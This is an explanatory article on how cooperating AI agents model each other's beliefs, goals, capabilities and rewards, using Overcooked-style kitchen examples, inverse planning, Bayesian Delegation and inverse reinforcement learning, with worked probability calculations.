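# Interpretability between cooperating agents: how agents model each other's beliefs, goals and rewards to coordinate

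## What does it mean for one agent to be interpretable to another?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. When several agents share a task, each does better if it can predict what the others will do. But an agent cannot directly observe another's goals, beliefs or skill at the task. One agent is interpretable to another to the extent that the second can infer these from what it observes and so correctly predict what the first will do.

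In what follows, the *observer* is an agent trying to predict another agent, the *partner*. In a team of two, each agent usually plays both roles. The observer's *partner model* is whatever it uses to predict the partner, whether an explicit table of probabilities or a pattern in the activations of a neural network. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes such a model in general as a function that takes in some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its current goal, or the class of its behaviour (e.g. "defensive").

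### A kitchen with two cooks

Much of the research on partner models comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Its standard cooperative setting has an unwieldy name, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), but the content is simple. At every step the environment is in some state. Each agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of that state, and picks an action. The actions of all the agents together determine, perhaps with some element of chance, the next state, and they earn a single reward that everyone shares. An agent's policy is its rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action, given all that this agent has so far observed and done. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, write the quantity that the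 team tries to maximise as

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where π stands for the policies of all the agents, sₜ for the state at step t, aₜ for the list of everyone's actions at that step, R for the shared reward function, and γ for a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less. The trouble lies in aₜ. An agent chooses only its own entry in that list. Which action is best for it depends on the entries that the others choose, so it needs some expectation about them.

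Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together, illustrates this. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. Two cooks move around a small grid. They must put three onions in a pot, leave the soup to cook for 20 steps, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever it is facing. The cooks cannot talk, so they must divide the work by watching each other. How much they need each other depends on the layout. In Cramped Room they mostly have to avoid collisions, while in Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a dish alone.

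A wrong expectation about another agent does more harm in cooperation than in competition, because a partner's unforeseen mistake lowers the shared score, while an opponent's can only help. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive one, an agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In the cooperative one, it expects its partner to help it reach 8 points, but gets 1, the worst result available, when the partner takes the wrong turn.

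In the original version, both cooks see the whole kitchen, but neither sees the other's policy, so each has to guess what the other will do. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) also limits what the cooks can see. A cook may see only the cells near it, and the recipe may be visible to only one cook. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a layout of this kind, in which the second cook has to infer the dish from the ingredients its partner carries to the pot. The methods that Gessler and colleagues tested did badly on such layouts when they paired agents from separate training runs. Results have since improved. Chirra and colleagues had coding agents (language models that write a policy as a program, test it and revise it) play the same layouts. On five of the six, policies that GPT-6 Astra wrote in separate runs came within 7 points of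 what each scored with its own counterpart.

### Four ways to be wrong about a cook

Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, trace the difficulty of interpreting an agent to a mismatch between its behaviour and what the observer's model of it predicts, even if the behaviour makes sense to the agent. The model can cover the agent's beliefs, goals, capabilities and reward function, and they also include what the observer can see and how much it can compute. An error in any of the first four makes the prediction wrong in a different way.

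Interpreting another agent partly means tracking its beliefs, which may differ from the observer's own. If a cook puts an onion in a closed cupboard and leaves, and a second cook moves it to a different cupboard, the first cook will return to the old one. An observer that assumes the returning cook knows what it knows will wrongly predict the new one. *ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of this scene 50 times, with three ingredients and a language model as the observer. The untrained model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.88 on where the ingredients really were, but only 0.74 on where the returning cook would look. After being trained to anticipate a partner's reasoning, it scored 0.88 on both questions. Sampling the untrained model's reasoning several times and taking the majority answer did as well on where the cook would look, without any training.

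An agent that is wrong about its partner's goal is likely to predict the wrong actions. Carroll and colleagues describe two cooks, one close to a finished soup and the dish dispenser, the other facing a pot that still lacks onions. Given the layout, the best plan is for the first cook to turn round and fetch an onion while the second plates the soup. But the first cook is already going for a plate. If the second assumes that its partner will play optimally, it expects the first to turn round and so keeps heading for a plate itself, which leaves both cooks going for a plate and nobody filling the pot.

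An observer may know its partner's goal but misjudge its capabilities, such as how fast it works. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) varied how many steps a cook had to wait between actions, separately for preparing ingredients and for serving, so some partners were quick at one job and slow at the other. An observer that mistakes a slow server for a fast one will expect soup to be served sooner than it is. In this set-up, the observer also decides which job its partner does, so it will assign the wrong one.

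The reward function is the most far-reaching of the four. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play, a method that uses a varied population of training partners, ignored the tomatoes and added onions, so the mixed soup matched no order and earned nothing. An observer that is wrong about a partner's goal wastes effort on one task, but an observer that is wrong about the reward function will go wrong again at every order where onions and tomatoes compete. In a Dec-POMDP, all agents share the reward defined by the task, but a partner that comes from elsewhere, or a person with their own tastes, may act as if maximising a different function. The observer needs to know that function.

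An agent's beliefs, goals, abilities and rewards can be hard to tell apart just by watching it. A cook standing idle by an empty pot may believe the pot is full, may be waiting to do another job, may be slow, or may not value soup.

### Explicable, predictable, legible

Chakraborti and colleagues also distinguish three terms that the robotics and planning literature had used in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways. When the observer knows the agent's goal, behaviour is *explicable* if it matches what the observer expects and *predictable* if the observer can tell how it will continue. Behaviour is *legible* if it lets the observer tell which goal the agent is pursuing. They make these definitions exact by counting completions, which are the ways to finish the plan, given the moves seen so far, that make sense in the observer's model. An explicable plan has at least one completion. A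 predictable plan leaves as few completions as possible, ideally one, and a legible plan leaves as few possible goals as it can.

A plan can be explicable without being predictable. In their example, a robot crosses a grid and cannot go backwards. In one case, the observer considers every route they draw optimal, so every route is explicable. But only one route starts with a move that leaves a single way to continue; the others leave two. Similarly, if there are two equally short ways round a kitchen counter, neither choice would surprise the other cook, who still would not know which side to keep clear.

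In another case, the observer knows the goal and expects the robot to go straight to it, but the robot takes a detour because its protruding arm might hit the wall. The detour is inexplicable to an observer who has not accounted for the arm (an error about capabilities), yet once the robot is on its way, the observer can predict exactly how it will continue. A predictable plan can therefore be inexplicable, but only after the robot has started to move. Before then, the observer has only its expectations to rely on, so it can predict only plans that it expects.

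To illustrate legibility, they mark three possible goals on the grid. One route reveals the goal with its first move, while another keeps all three likely early on. Sivakumaran and colleagues built a similar situation in a kitchen, where the partner started midway between the onions to the west and the dishes to the east. As the partner stepped east, their trained agent gave more probability to samples of reasoning that ended at the dishes and less to those that ended at the onions.

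The contrast between legible and predictable is older. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, treated the two as inferences in opposite directions, from goal to movement and from movement to goal, and their experiments confirmed that the two can conflict. (Robotics papers of that period tend to call motion "predictable" when it matches expectation, which in the later vocabulary is "explicable", so the word needs some care.)

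Explicability, legibility and predictability can also be expressed as probabilities. In *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021), the observer divides its belief among several candidate models of the agent and the hypothesis that none of them fits. Explicability increases with the total probability of the candidate models, legibility with the probability of those that have the agent's true goal, and predictability with the probability of the moves the agent then makes.

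Suppose the observer assigns probabilities of 0.45 to "fetching onions", 0.45 to "fetching a dish" and 0.10 to "neither", and the partner is after a dish. The partner's behaviour so far scores 0.90 for explicability but only 0.45 for legibility. A step towards the dishes might change the probabilities to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, which raises both scores. If the partner walks in circles instead and "neither" rises to 0.80, legibility cannot exceed 0.20. Inexplicable behaviour is therefore also illegible. Earlier definitions of legibility did not capture this because they assumed the observer was certain that the partner had one of the listed goals. Under those definitions, an absurdly roundabout route could count as highly legible if it would have been even more absurd for every other goal.

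### An observer that acts and learns

Chakraborti and colleagues had human observers in mind. They note that all the work they surveyed treats the observer as passive, typically a person who watches a robot once. Their definitions also apply when the observer is an agent working alongside the one it observes, but some of their assumptions do not.

Observers differ in where their expectations come from. For simple motion, researchers can assume that a person expects short paths. An artificial agent's expectations depend on its training, so the same walk across a kitchen may be explicable to one observer but not to another.

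The observer's own actions change what the partner does next, so useful predictions are conditional on them, such as what the partner will do if the observer takes the left side of the counter. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that predictable behaviour, pursued in isolation, can harm a collaborator, and they cite a study with people in which legibility was more desirable than predictability for joint work. A likely reason is that knowing a partner's goal remains useful when circumstances change in ways that would make a forecast of its exact steps wrong.

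An observer that meets the same partner repeatedly can correct its model, and Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that explicable behaviour matters less as observers get used to an agent's quirks. Legibility and predictability would still matter, since even with a perfect model of a cook, an observer may not know which of two good routes it will take. But the partner may also be learning, and a model fitted to its past behaviour will become inaccurate as it adapts. Albrecht and Stone report that early modelling methods assumed fixed behaviour to avoid tracking such changes. If the partner is also modelling the observer, each is adjusting to the other. Sreedharan and colleagues deliberately exclude this case by assuming that the observer does not think the agent is shaping its behaviour for an audience.

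### Reading a partner and reading a network

In machine learning, "interpretability" more often means a researcher's inspection of a trained network. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) argues for applying its methods to teams of agents, for instance to trace which inputs drove a decision or which internal components carry it out. The researcher can examine the network's internals and take as long as needed, whereas an observer in a kitchen usually has only the partner's behaviour to go on and must predict it before the next move. A cook may therefore be easy to work with even if no researcher can decipher its network, and one that runs on a short, readable program may still baffle a partner that sees only its steps.

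Researchers can look inside an agent to check whether it has a model of its partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read a partner's speed from an agent's memory. The agent's training had not rewarded it for representing that speed. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data, but they improved as the agent saw more of its partner, as expected if the agent builds its model from observation. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a different check, for an agent that predicts the next state of the kitchen. Comparing the partner's current position with its predicted position shows which move the agent expects.

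A probe can show that an agent's network encodes information, but not that the agent uses it. Mon-Williams and colleagues also probed an observer that had trained with no influence over its partner's choice of job, and so had less use for knowing the partner's speed. The probes still became more accurate over the episode, though by much less. Their behavioural evidence therefore matters as much as the probes. The observer whose memory held the most information about its partners' speeds also did best at matching partners to the jobs they were faster at. This is only a correlation, but it links what the network encodes to how the observer behaves.

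## How does an agent infer a partner's goals and beliefs from its actions?

Inverse planning infers an agent's goal from its actions by working out which goal would have made those actions sensible. It reverses planning, which starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people understand each other, and compared it to vision, which works back from an image to the scene that produced it. Researchers have since built the same procedure into artificial agents. The resulting partner model is easy to inspect because it is a list of goals, each with a probability.

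### From goals to actions and back

The observer begins with a list of goals that the partner might have and a prior probability for each. For every goal g on the list it solves a planning problem. The solution gives Q_g(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then heading for g as efficiently as possible. The observer must now turn these values into a forecast. It could predict that the partner will always take the best action, but then one clumsy step would rule out the partner's true goal for good. The usual remedy is the softmax, or Boltzmann, model of a noisily rational partner, which makes better actions more likely and no action impossible:

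P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions open to the partner, and β expresses how rational the observer takes the partner to be. At β = 0 the partner acts at random. As β grows, the best action takes almost all of the probability. When the partner acts, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(g | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, g) P(g)

Here P(g) is the probability the observer gave to goal g before the action, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer rescales the results to add up to 1. The observer then uses the new probabilities as the prior for the next action.

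Suppose a cook stands at a junction and wants either onions, which are to the left, or dishes, which are to the right. Going toward the item it wants is worth 2, and going the other way is worth 0. The observer starts with even odds. If it assumes its partner's rationality is β = 1, it expects a cook that wants onions to go left with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88, and a cook that wants dishes to go left with probability 0.12. One step left therefore raises the probability of onions to 0.88, and a second step left at an identical junction raises it to 0.98. With β = 0.5, it takes two steps to reach 0.88. Each step left multiplies the odds on onions by e^(2β), so the observer learns faster when it assumes its partner is more rational.

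A high β can make the observer overconfident. With β = 3, a single step left raises the probability that the goal is onions to 0.998, so if the cook only stepped aside to let somebody pass, the observer becomes almost certain of the wrong goal. A β that worked in one task may not suit another, because only the product of β and Q enters the formula, and doubling every Q-value has the same effect as doubling β.

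To predict the next move, the observer averages over the goals it still considers possible. After one step left with β = 1, the probability of another step left is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79. This is lower than the 0.88 the observer would predict if it knew that the cook wanted onions, because the observer could be wrong about the goal.

An action helps reveal a partner's goal only if the partner would act differently under another possible goal. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a ring-shaped kitchen with three recipes: one onion and two tomatoes, two onions and one tomato, or one of each. The first onion in the pot is consistent with all three recipes, but a second leaves only the two-onion recipe. The cooks can't see each other from opposite sides of the ring, so a cook there often has to rely on the contents of the pot instead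 of its partner's movements.

### Goals that change on the way

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning against human judgement. They showed 16 people animations of an agent moving through simple mazes with three marked goals, and asked at various points how likely each goal was. People took account of routes that the agent had not used. When the agent walked around a wall with a gap in it, they judged the goal that the gap led to less likely than when it took the same path around a solid wall.

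The correlation with people's ratings was 0.82 for a model in which the agent keeps one fixed goal and 0.97 for a model in which the goal can change. A crude rule that uses only the latest move, and assumes that the agent wants whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. The rule and the changing-goal model differed mainly where the latest steps fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier part of the path distinguished them. In simple surroundings, then, an observer may do almost as well by just watching where its partner is heading.

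The fixed-goal model did best with β = 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β = 2. The fixed-goal model needed the lower value, which assumes noisier actions, because it could not represent a change of mind and had to treat every change of direction as noise. An observer with too narrow a set of hypotheses will likewise mistake a purposeful partner for an erratic one and learn slowly from its actions.

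Suppose the cook at the junction goes left twice and then right, with β = 1. An observer that assumes a fixed goal still assigns onions a probability of 0.88 after the step right. If the observer instead allows a one-in-ten chance that the cook switches goals between steps, it assigns onions 0.97 after the two steps left, only slightly less than with a fixed goal, but 0.49 after the step right. Allowing for switches makes the observer slightly less certain about a partner whose goal stays the same, but lets it detect a change much sooner.

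An agent sometimes takes a detour to run an errand on the way to its goal, not because the goal has changed. In another of the experiments, the agent repeatedly passed through the same spot from different starting points. People came to expect this, and only a model with intermediate goals predicted their expectations well (a correlation of 0.96, against 0.54 or less for the other models).

### Strange goal or mistaken belief?

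All of these models assume that the partner's beliefs are true, so they attribute every odd action to its goal or to noise, even when the partner is misinformed.

Suppose there are onions in the left of two closed cupboards and tomatoes in the right. While a cook is away, the observer swaps the contents. The cook comes back and heads left. As in the junction example, the cupboard where the cook expects to find what it wants is worth 2, the other is worth 0, and β is 1. If the observer assumes the cook knows about the swap, it infers with probability 0.88 that the cook wants tomatoes. If the observer is 90% sure the cook missed the swap, it infers with probability 0.80 that the cook wants onions.

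Now suppose the observer doesn't know whether the cook saw the swap. After the cook steps left, the probability that it wants onions is still 0.5, and so is the probability that it is misinformed, but the two are now correlated. If the cook wants onions, it is misinformed with probability 0.88, and if it wants tomatoes, it is up to date with the same probability. So if the observer later learns that the cook is making onion soup, it can infer that the cook is probably about to open the wrong cupboard. The observer has to infer goals and beliefs jointly because separate estimates would lose this correlation.

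Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, made the joint inference exact. For a single action a, their model computes

P(b₀, b₁, d, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) · P(b₁ | o, b₀) · P(o | s) · P(b₀, d, s)

Read from right to left, the formula describes one step of the agent's behaviour. The agent starts with a belief b₀ and desires d in a situation s. It sees o, which depends on what is in its line of sight, and revises its belief to b₁. Then it acts on the revised belief and its desires, again through a softmax. The real situation affects the action only through what the agent sees. For planning, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) similarly calculates the cost of reaching the goal from the state the agent believes it is in. *Who Knows What* (2026) treats working out what the agent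 could have seen as a separate task from inferring the mental states that explain its behaviour.

In their food truck example, a student leaves his office and sees a Korean truck. He walks past it and around a building to a second parking spot, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he most wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck would be in the far spot. Because the Mexican truck is not in the scene, a method that considers only visible objects as possible goals cannot infer what he wanted most.

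Across 73 scenarios of this kind, the joint model's estimates correlated with people's judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the agent's beliefs were true scored −0.02 on beliefs, as one would expect, but it also fell to 0.72 on desires, so leaving out beliefs makes inferences about desires worse too. A simple rule based on the direction of movement, with weights fitted to the data, did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77). This fits the theory less well, although the rule did much worse on desires (0.62) and its belief estimates mostly fell into two clusters.

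An observer can use the same method to learn about the world from its partner's actions. In a second experiment, people saw only the agent's path and had to infer which food cart stood where. The joint model's inferences correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the version that assumes the agent's beliefs are true. A cook that cannot see into a cupboard could learn something about its contents from a partner that looks inside and walks away.

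These comparisons show that the model reasons much as people do, but they do not test whether its inferences help a team, because the observers only watched.

### Bayesian Delegation: inferring who does what

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) was an early extension of inverse planning to several agents, used to infer whether one agent was helping or hindering another. An agent working in the team must also decide how to act on such an inference. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gave agents a method for this called Bayesian Delegation.

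The setting is again a kitchen based on Overcooked, but with different recipes. The cooks chop tomatoes and lettuce, put them on a plate and deliver it. They have at most 100 steps and try to use as few as possible. Every cook sees the whole kitchen, so none has false beliefs about it, but no cook knows which subtask the others have chosen.

Each cook therefore keeps a probability for every possible allocation of cooks to subtasks. Two cooks and two subtasks give four allocations, two in which the cooks split the work and two in which both do the same subtask. The prior gives more weight to allocations that the team can finish sooner, and none to subtasks that nobody can start yet. After every step, the cook scores how well each allocation explains what everyone has just done, using the softmax with β = 1.3, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then does its own part of the most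 probable allocation. If its partner has a different subtask, it plans a route that allows for the partner's expected movements. If they share a subtask, it plans as if a single planner controlled both cooks and carries out its own half of the plan, so two cooks can pass a tomato over a counter without having agreed to.

A cook even infers its own role from what all the cooks can observe, as an outsider would, and ignores its own earlier private intentions. Reasoning from the same evidence helps the cooks settle on the same allocation of tasks, but they plan separately and can still reach different conclusions.

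Wang and colleagues compared this with four simpler agents. One starts with equal probabilities for all allocations ("uniform priors") and one never updates its prior ("fixed beliefs"). A third, "divide and conquer", rules out sharing a subtask, and the "greedy" one takes whatever it can finish fastest and ignores its partners. Each played with copies of itself, in three kitchens with three recipes each. The averages were:

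| Agent | Steps, two cooks | Subtasks completed, two cooks | Steps, three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 34.5 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 41.3 |
| Uniform priors | 50.4 | 94% | 56.8 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 61% | 67.2 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 57% | 75.9 |

Bayesian Delegation was the fastest method with both two and three cooks. With two cooks, updating beliefs from the partner's actions saved only 2.3 steps compared with never updating, while starting from an uninformed prior added 15. Most of the coordination therefore comes from the prior. All the cooks compute it from the same visible kitchen, so they can often agree on a sensible division of labour before anyone moves. Inference matters more with three cooks, where it saves almost 7 steps, and when the kitchen leaves several good options. For example, when a full-length counter splits the room,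 neither cook can make a salad alone, and they can assemble it in three different orders. Cooks that did not learn from each other's actions often got stuck there, one holding a plate and the other the lettuce, each waiting to combine them.

The results with unfamiliar partners are more modest. Greedy cooks took about 71 steps together, and a greedy cook paired with a Bayesian Delegation agent took 59, so one good observer can help a team somewhat. But averaged over pairings with the other types, Bayesian Delegation agents needed 48.3 steps, agents with uniform priors 48.8, and agents with fixed beliefs 50.0. The first two averages are too close to tell apart, given standard errors of about 0.75. The partners also weren't very unfamiliar, since they all worked with the same list of subtasks, which is much of what an observer would have to guess about a real stranger.

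Another limit Wang and colleagues mention is that a cook on a shared subtask cannot tell when its own part is done. After passing the lettuce over the counter for its partner to chop, for example, it still counts itself as busy with that subtask when it should move on to the next.

### What the observer has to know in advance

Inverse planning can only infer goals that are on the observer's list. If the true goal is missing, Bayes' rule will not reveal this, because the probabilities of the listed goals must still add up to 1. The observer instead becomes more confident in whichever listed goal fits the actions best. If the cook at the junction wants an unlisted knife that is also to the left, the observer still gives onions a probability of 0.98 after two steps. Adding the hypothesis "none of these", as Sreedharan and colleagues do in their measures of interpretability, lets the observer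 notice the problem but not identify what the cook wants. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes inferring goals within a known set and inferring goals outside it a basic division in its typology of social inference. Recovering a partner's full reward function from its behaviour is even harder.

The softmax can fail too, because real mistakes are not distributed as it predicts. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through grid mazes to a goal square. Its choices became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and more cluttered, so no single β would fit its behaviour in all of them. An observer that set β using the easy mazes would treat mistakes in the hard ones as stronger evidence about the agent's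 goal than they are. Some errors were also systematic. In mazes with a key but no door to open, the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. An observer that included "get the key" among the possible goals would infer that the agent wanted the key, while one that didn't would treat those moves as random errors. The paper also warns that an agent that keeps failing to reach a goal may still have that goal but lack the skill to reach it.

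Inference also takes a lot of computation, because the observer must solve a planning problem for each candidate goal, or for each combination of goal and belief when it infers beliefs too. Baker and colleagues note that exact planning for an agent with incomplete information is intractable in general, and they used approximations even for their small food-truck scenes. In Bayesian Delegation, the number of allocations grows as the number of subtasks raised to the power of the number of cooks, so three subtasks and three cooks allow 27. One of Wang and colleagues' two-cook runs took roughly three hours on a single processor core.

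An observer can avoid building a separate model of its partner by treating the partner as a copy of itself. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) estimates a partner's current job from how likely the observer's own controller would have been to make the same moves. However, the observer may misread a partner that does the same job differently from how it would.

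### Letting a language model fill in the parts

Much of the recent work uses a language model for one or more of these ingredients, since it has general knowledge of what people and agents tend to want and do. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), the model estimates the probability of each action under each hypothesis, and the method selects the hypothesis with the highest accumulated likelihood. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) splits the inference into two steps for a robot that builds alongside a person. One call to the language model lists what the person would plausibly do under each candidate goal, and another judges how well each list matches what the person did.

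Both still start from a given set of hypotheses. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has the language model propose the candidate goals and beliefs as well, so nobody has to list them by hand. The method also chooses which mental variables to include. It starts with a small model of the agent, then adds variables, such as a belief, or earlier moments of the story if they increase certainty in the answer enough to justify the extra computation. However, it decides when to stop by how certain the answer is, and a certain answer can still be wrong, for instance if the language model never proposed the true goal.

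These methods are also slow, because they call a language model many times for every inference. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, judged AutoToM too slow for helping a partner in real time and moved the expensive part into training. They train a small language model to watch a partner and write down several hypotheses mᵢ about its goal, with probabilities qᵢ. During training it earns the reward

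R = Σᵢ qᵢ [ log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ) ] − Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

A planner or another language model estimates the first probability, so nobody has to label the partner's true goals. For a given set of hypotheses, the reward is highest when the qᵢ equal the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. After training, the small model answers in one pass, without planning for each goal.

Each part of the formula prevents a particular failure. Without the prior P(mᵢ), the model can score well by inferring that the partner wants every object in the house, since that goal would explain almost any action. Without the last term, it scores best by putting all its probability on a single hypothesis, even when the evidence is weak. In a simulated household, a helper that used the trained model let its partner finish 19.1% faster. The gain dropped to 17.0% without the prior, to 10.3% when the model gave only one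 hypothesis, and to 5.2% without the last term. These results suggest that a helper that has to act early benefits from staying uncertain about its partner's goal.

Two larger models without this training, both since superseded, had uneven results. In the household, Gemini-3-Flash achieved a time saving of 17.7% and GPT-5.2 achieved 9.4%. In a simpler grid world, where the trained model saved 24.5%, neither saved any time because their guesses about the goal changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. When 12 people took the partner's place in the household, the trained model saved them 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash saved them 23.4%, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance.

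## Can an agent recover its partner's reward function?

An observer that knows its partner's goal knows what the partner is trying to do now, but with the partner's reward function it could also predict what the partner will do in situations that have never come up. Suppose an observer has watched a cook fetch onions a hundred times, and then the onions run out. The observer has never seen this case, and the label "fetching onions" no longer fits. But if it knows how much the cook values each kind of soup and how much the cook dislikes walking, it can plan from those values and predict what the cook will turn to. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) gives this as one advantage of inferring rewards over copying behaviour, since a learner can optimise the reward again in a new environment.

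Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. Like inverse planning, it needs a behavioural model, such as the softmax, that links what an agent wants to what it does. Inverse planning usually compares a short list of goals, while IRL considers every way of assigning numerical rewards to what can happen.

### One behaviour, many rewards

An agent cannot infer a unique reward function from its partner's behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Doubling every reward does not change which action is best. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) adds the example of an agent that walks from A to B, either because it is attracted to B or because it wants to get away from A.

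Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a less obvious source of ambiguity, now called potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for a step from state s to state s′ as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that the optimal policy stays the same, whatever Φ is.

Suppose a cook can make onion soup for 10 points or tomato soup for 8. Each takes two steps, picking up the ingredient and then finishing the soup, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 2 at the start, 0 when the cook holds an onion, 10 when it holds a tomato, and 0 at the end.

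| Soup and reward function | First step | Second step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion, original | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Tomato, original | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Onion, shaped | −2 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Tomato, shaped | 7 | −2 | 5.2 |

The shaped reward gives 7 points for picking up a tomato and subtracts 2 for picking up an onion, but onion soup still comes out 1.8 points ahead. Shaping adds the value of Φ for a state when the cook enters it and subtracts that value when the cook leaves, so every plan's total falls by the same 2 points, the value of Φ at the start. An observer that settled on the shaped reward would think that the cook likes handling tomatoes, and nothing in this kitchen would prove it wrong. Occasional mistakes by the cook would not help either, because shaping lowers the value of all the actions in a state by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

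The error shows up when circumstances change. If the cook becomes more impatient and γ drops to 0.5, onion soup still scores higher under the original reward, by 5 to 4, but tomato soup now scores higher under the shaped reward, by 6 to 3, because the discounted terms no longer cancel.

A change in how the kitchen works can do the same. Suppose a faulty stove burns half of all soups. A cook that uses it may value good soup at 10 and burnt soup at 0, both at 5, or good soup at 0 and burnt soup at 10. A soup from the stove is worth 5 on average in each case, so all three cooks behave alike until someone repairs it.

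Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this problem arises under all the standard behavioural models. An observer cannot be sure that a reward learned in one environment will give the right optimal policy once the discount factor or the effects of actions change. This weakens the main argument for inferring rewards, that they carry over to new situations. However, the result only rules out a guarantee of an exact match, and Skalse and Abate expect small changes to cause only small errors. Observers can also narrow down the possible rewards by watching the same partner in several kitchens.

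### The cook who only fetches onions

So far the observer has known its partner's abilities and beliefs. Now suppose it knows neither, and its partner, a cook, only ever fetches onions. The cook may prefer that job, be slow at plating, or think the plates are gone.

The observer should respond differently in each case. If the cook prefers onions, the observer should do the plating itself and expect the cook to keep bringing onions even when the pots are full. If the cook is slow, it should fetch onions while the pots need them, but can help with the plating when it has nothing else to do. If the cook thinks the plates are gone, the observer only has to show it where they are, and they can then divide the work however they like.

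More watching won't settle the matter. All three cooks fetch onions with the same probability, so each new trip leaves the observer's odds where they were. But the observer can act, for instance by handing the cook a plate. Suppose it gives the three explanations equal odds beforehand and expects the following reactions:

| Explanation | Puts the plate down | Plates slowly | Plates quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
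| Prefers onions | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Slow at plating | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Thinks plates are gone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

If the cook plates quickly, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.80 that it had thought the plates were gone. If it plates slowly, the probability that it is slow is 0.81. If it puts the plate down, the evidence is less conclusive. The probability that it prefers onions rises to 0.67, but the probability that it is slow is still 0.25, because a cook that knows it is slow may sensibly leave the job to its partner.

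Without such a test, the observer cannot expect to learn both what its partner wants and how well the partner pursues it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann for learners that infer both a reward and a behavioural model from the same behaviour. Some degenerate solutions always remain, even if the learner prefers the simplest explanation. For example, a cook that loves onions and plans well behaves the same way as one that hates onions and always picks the worst action available.

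### Wrong assumptions about the partner

The observer has to assume some model of its partner's behaviour, and if that model is wrong enough, the inferred reward will be wrong too. Of the three common models that Skalse and Abate analysed, the one that assumes the partner always acts optimally tolerates no error. The softmax model tolerates more. An observer that assumes a softmax will infer a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the partner takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally, even if the partner's mistakes don't follow a softmax.

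A team may need more than that. If the observer takes the job its partner likes best, it has to know which job the partner likes second best, and so on down the list. For the observer to rank all policies correctly, the softmax model can be wrong only about β, the assumed degree of rationality. The third model, which assumes that the partner maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, can likewise be wrong only about the size of the bonus.

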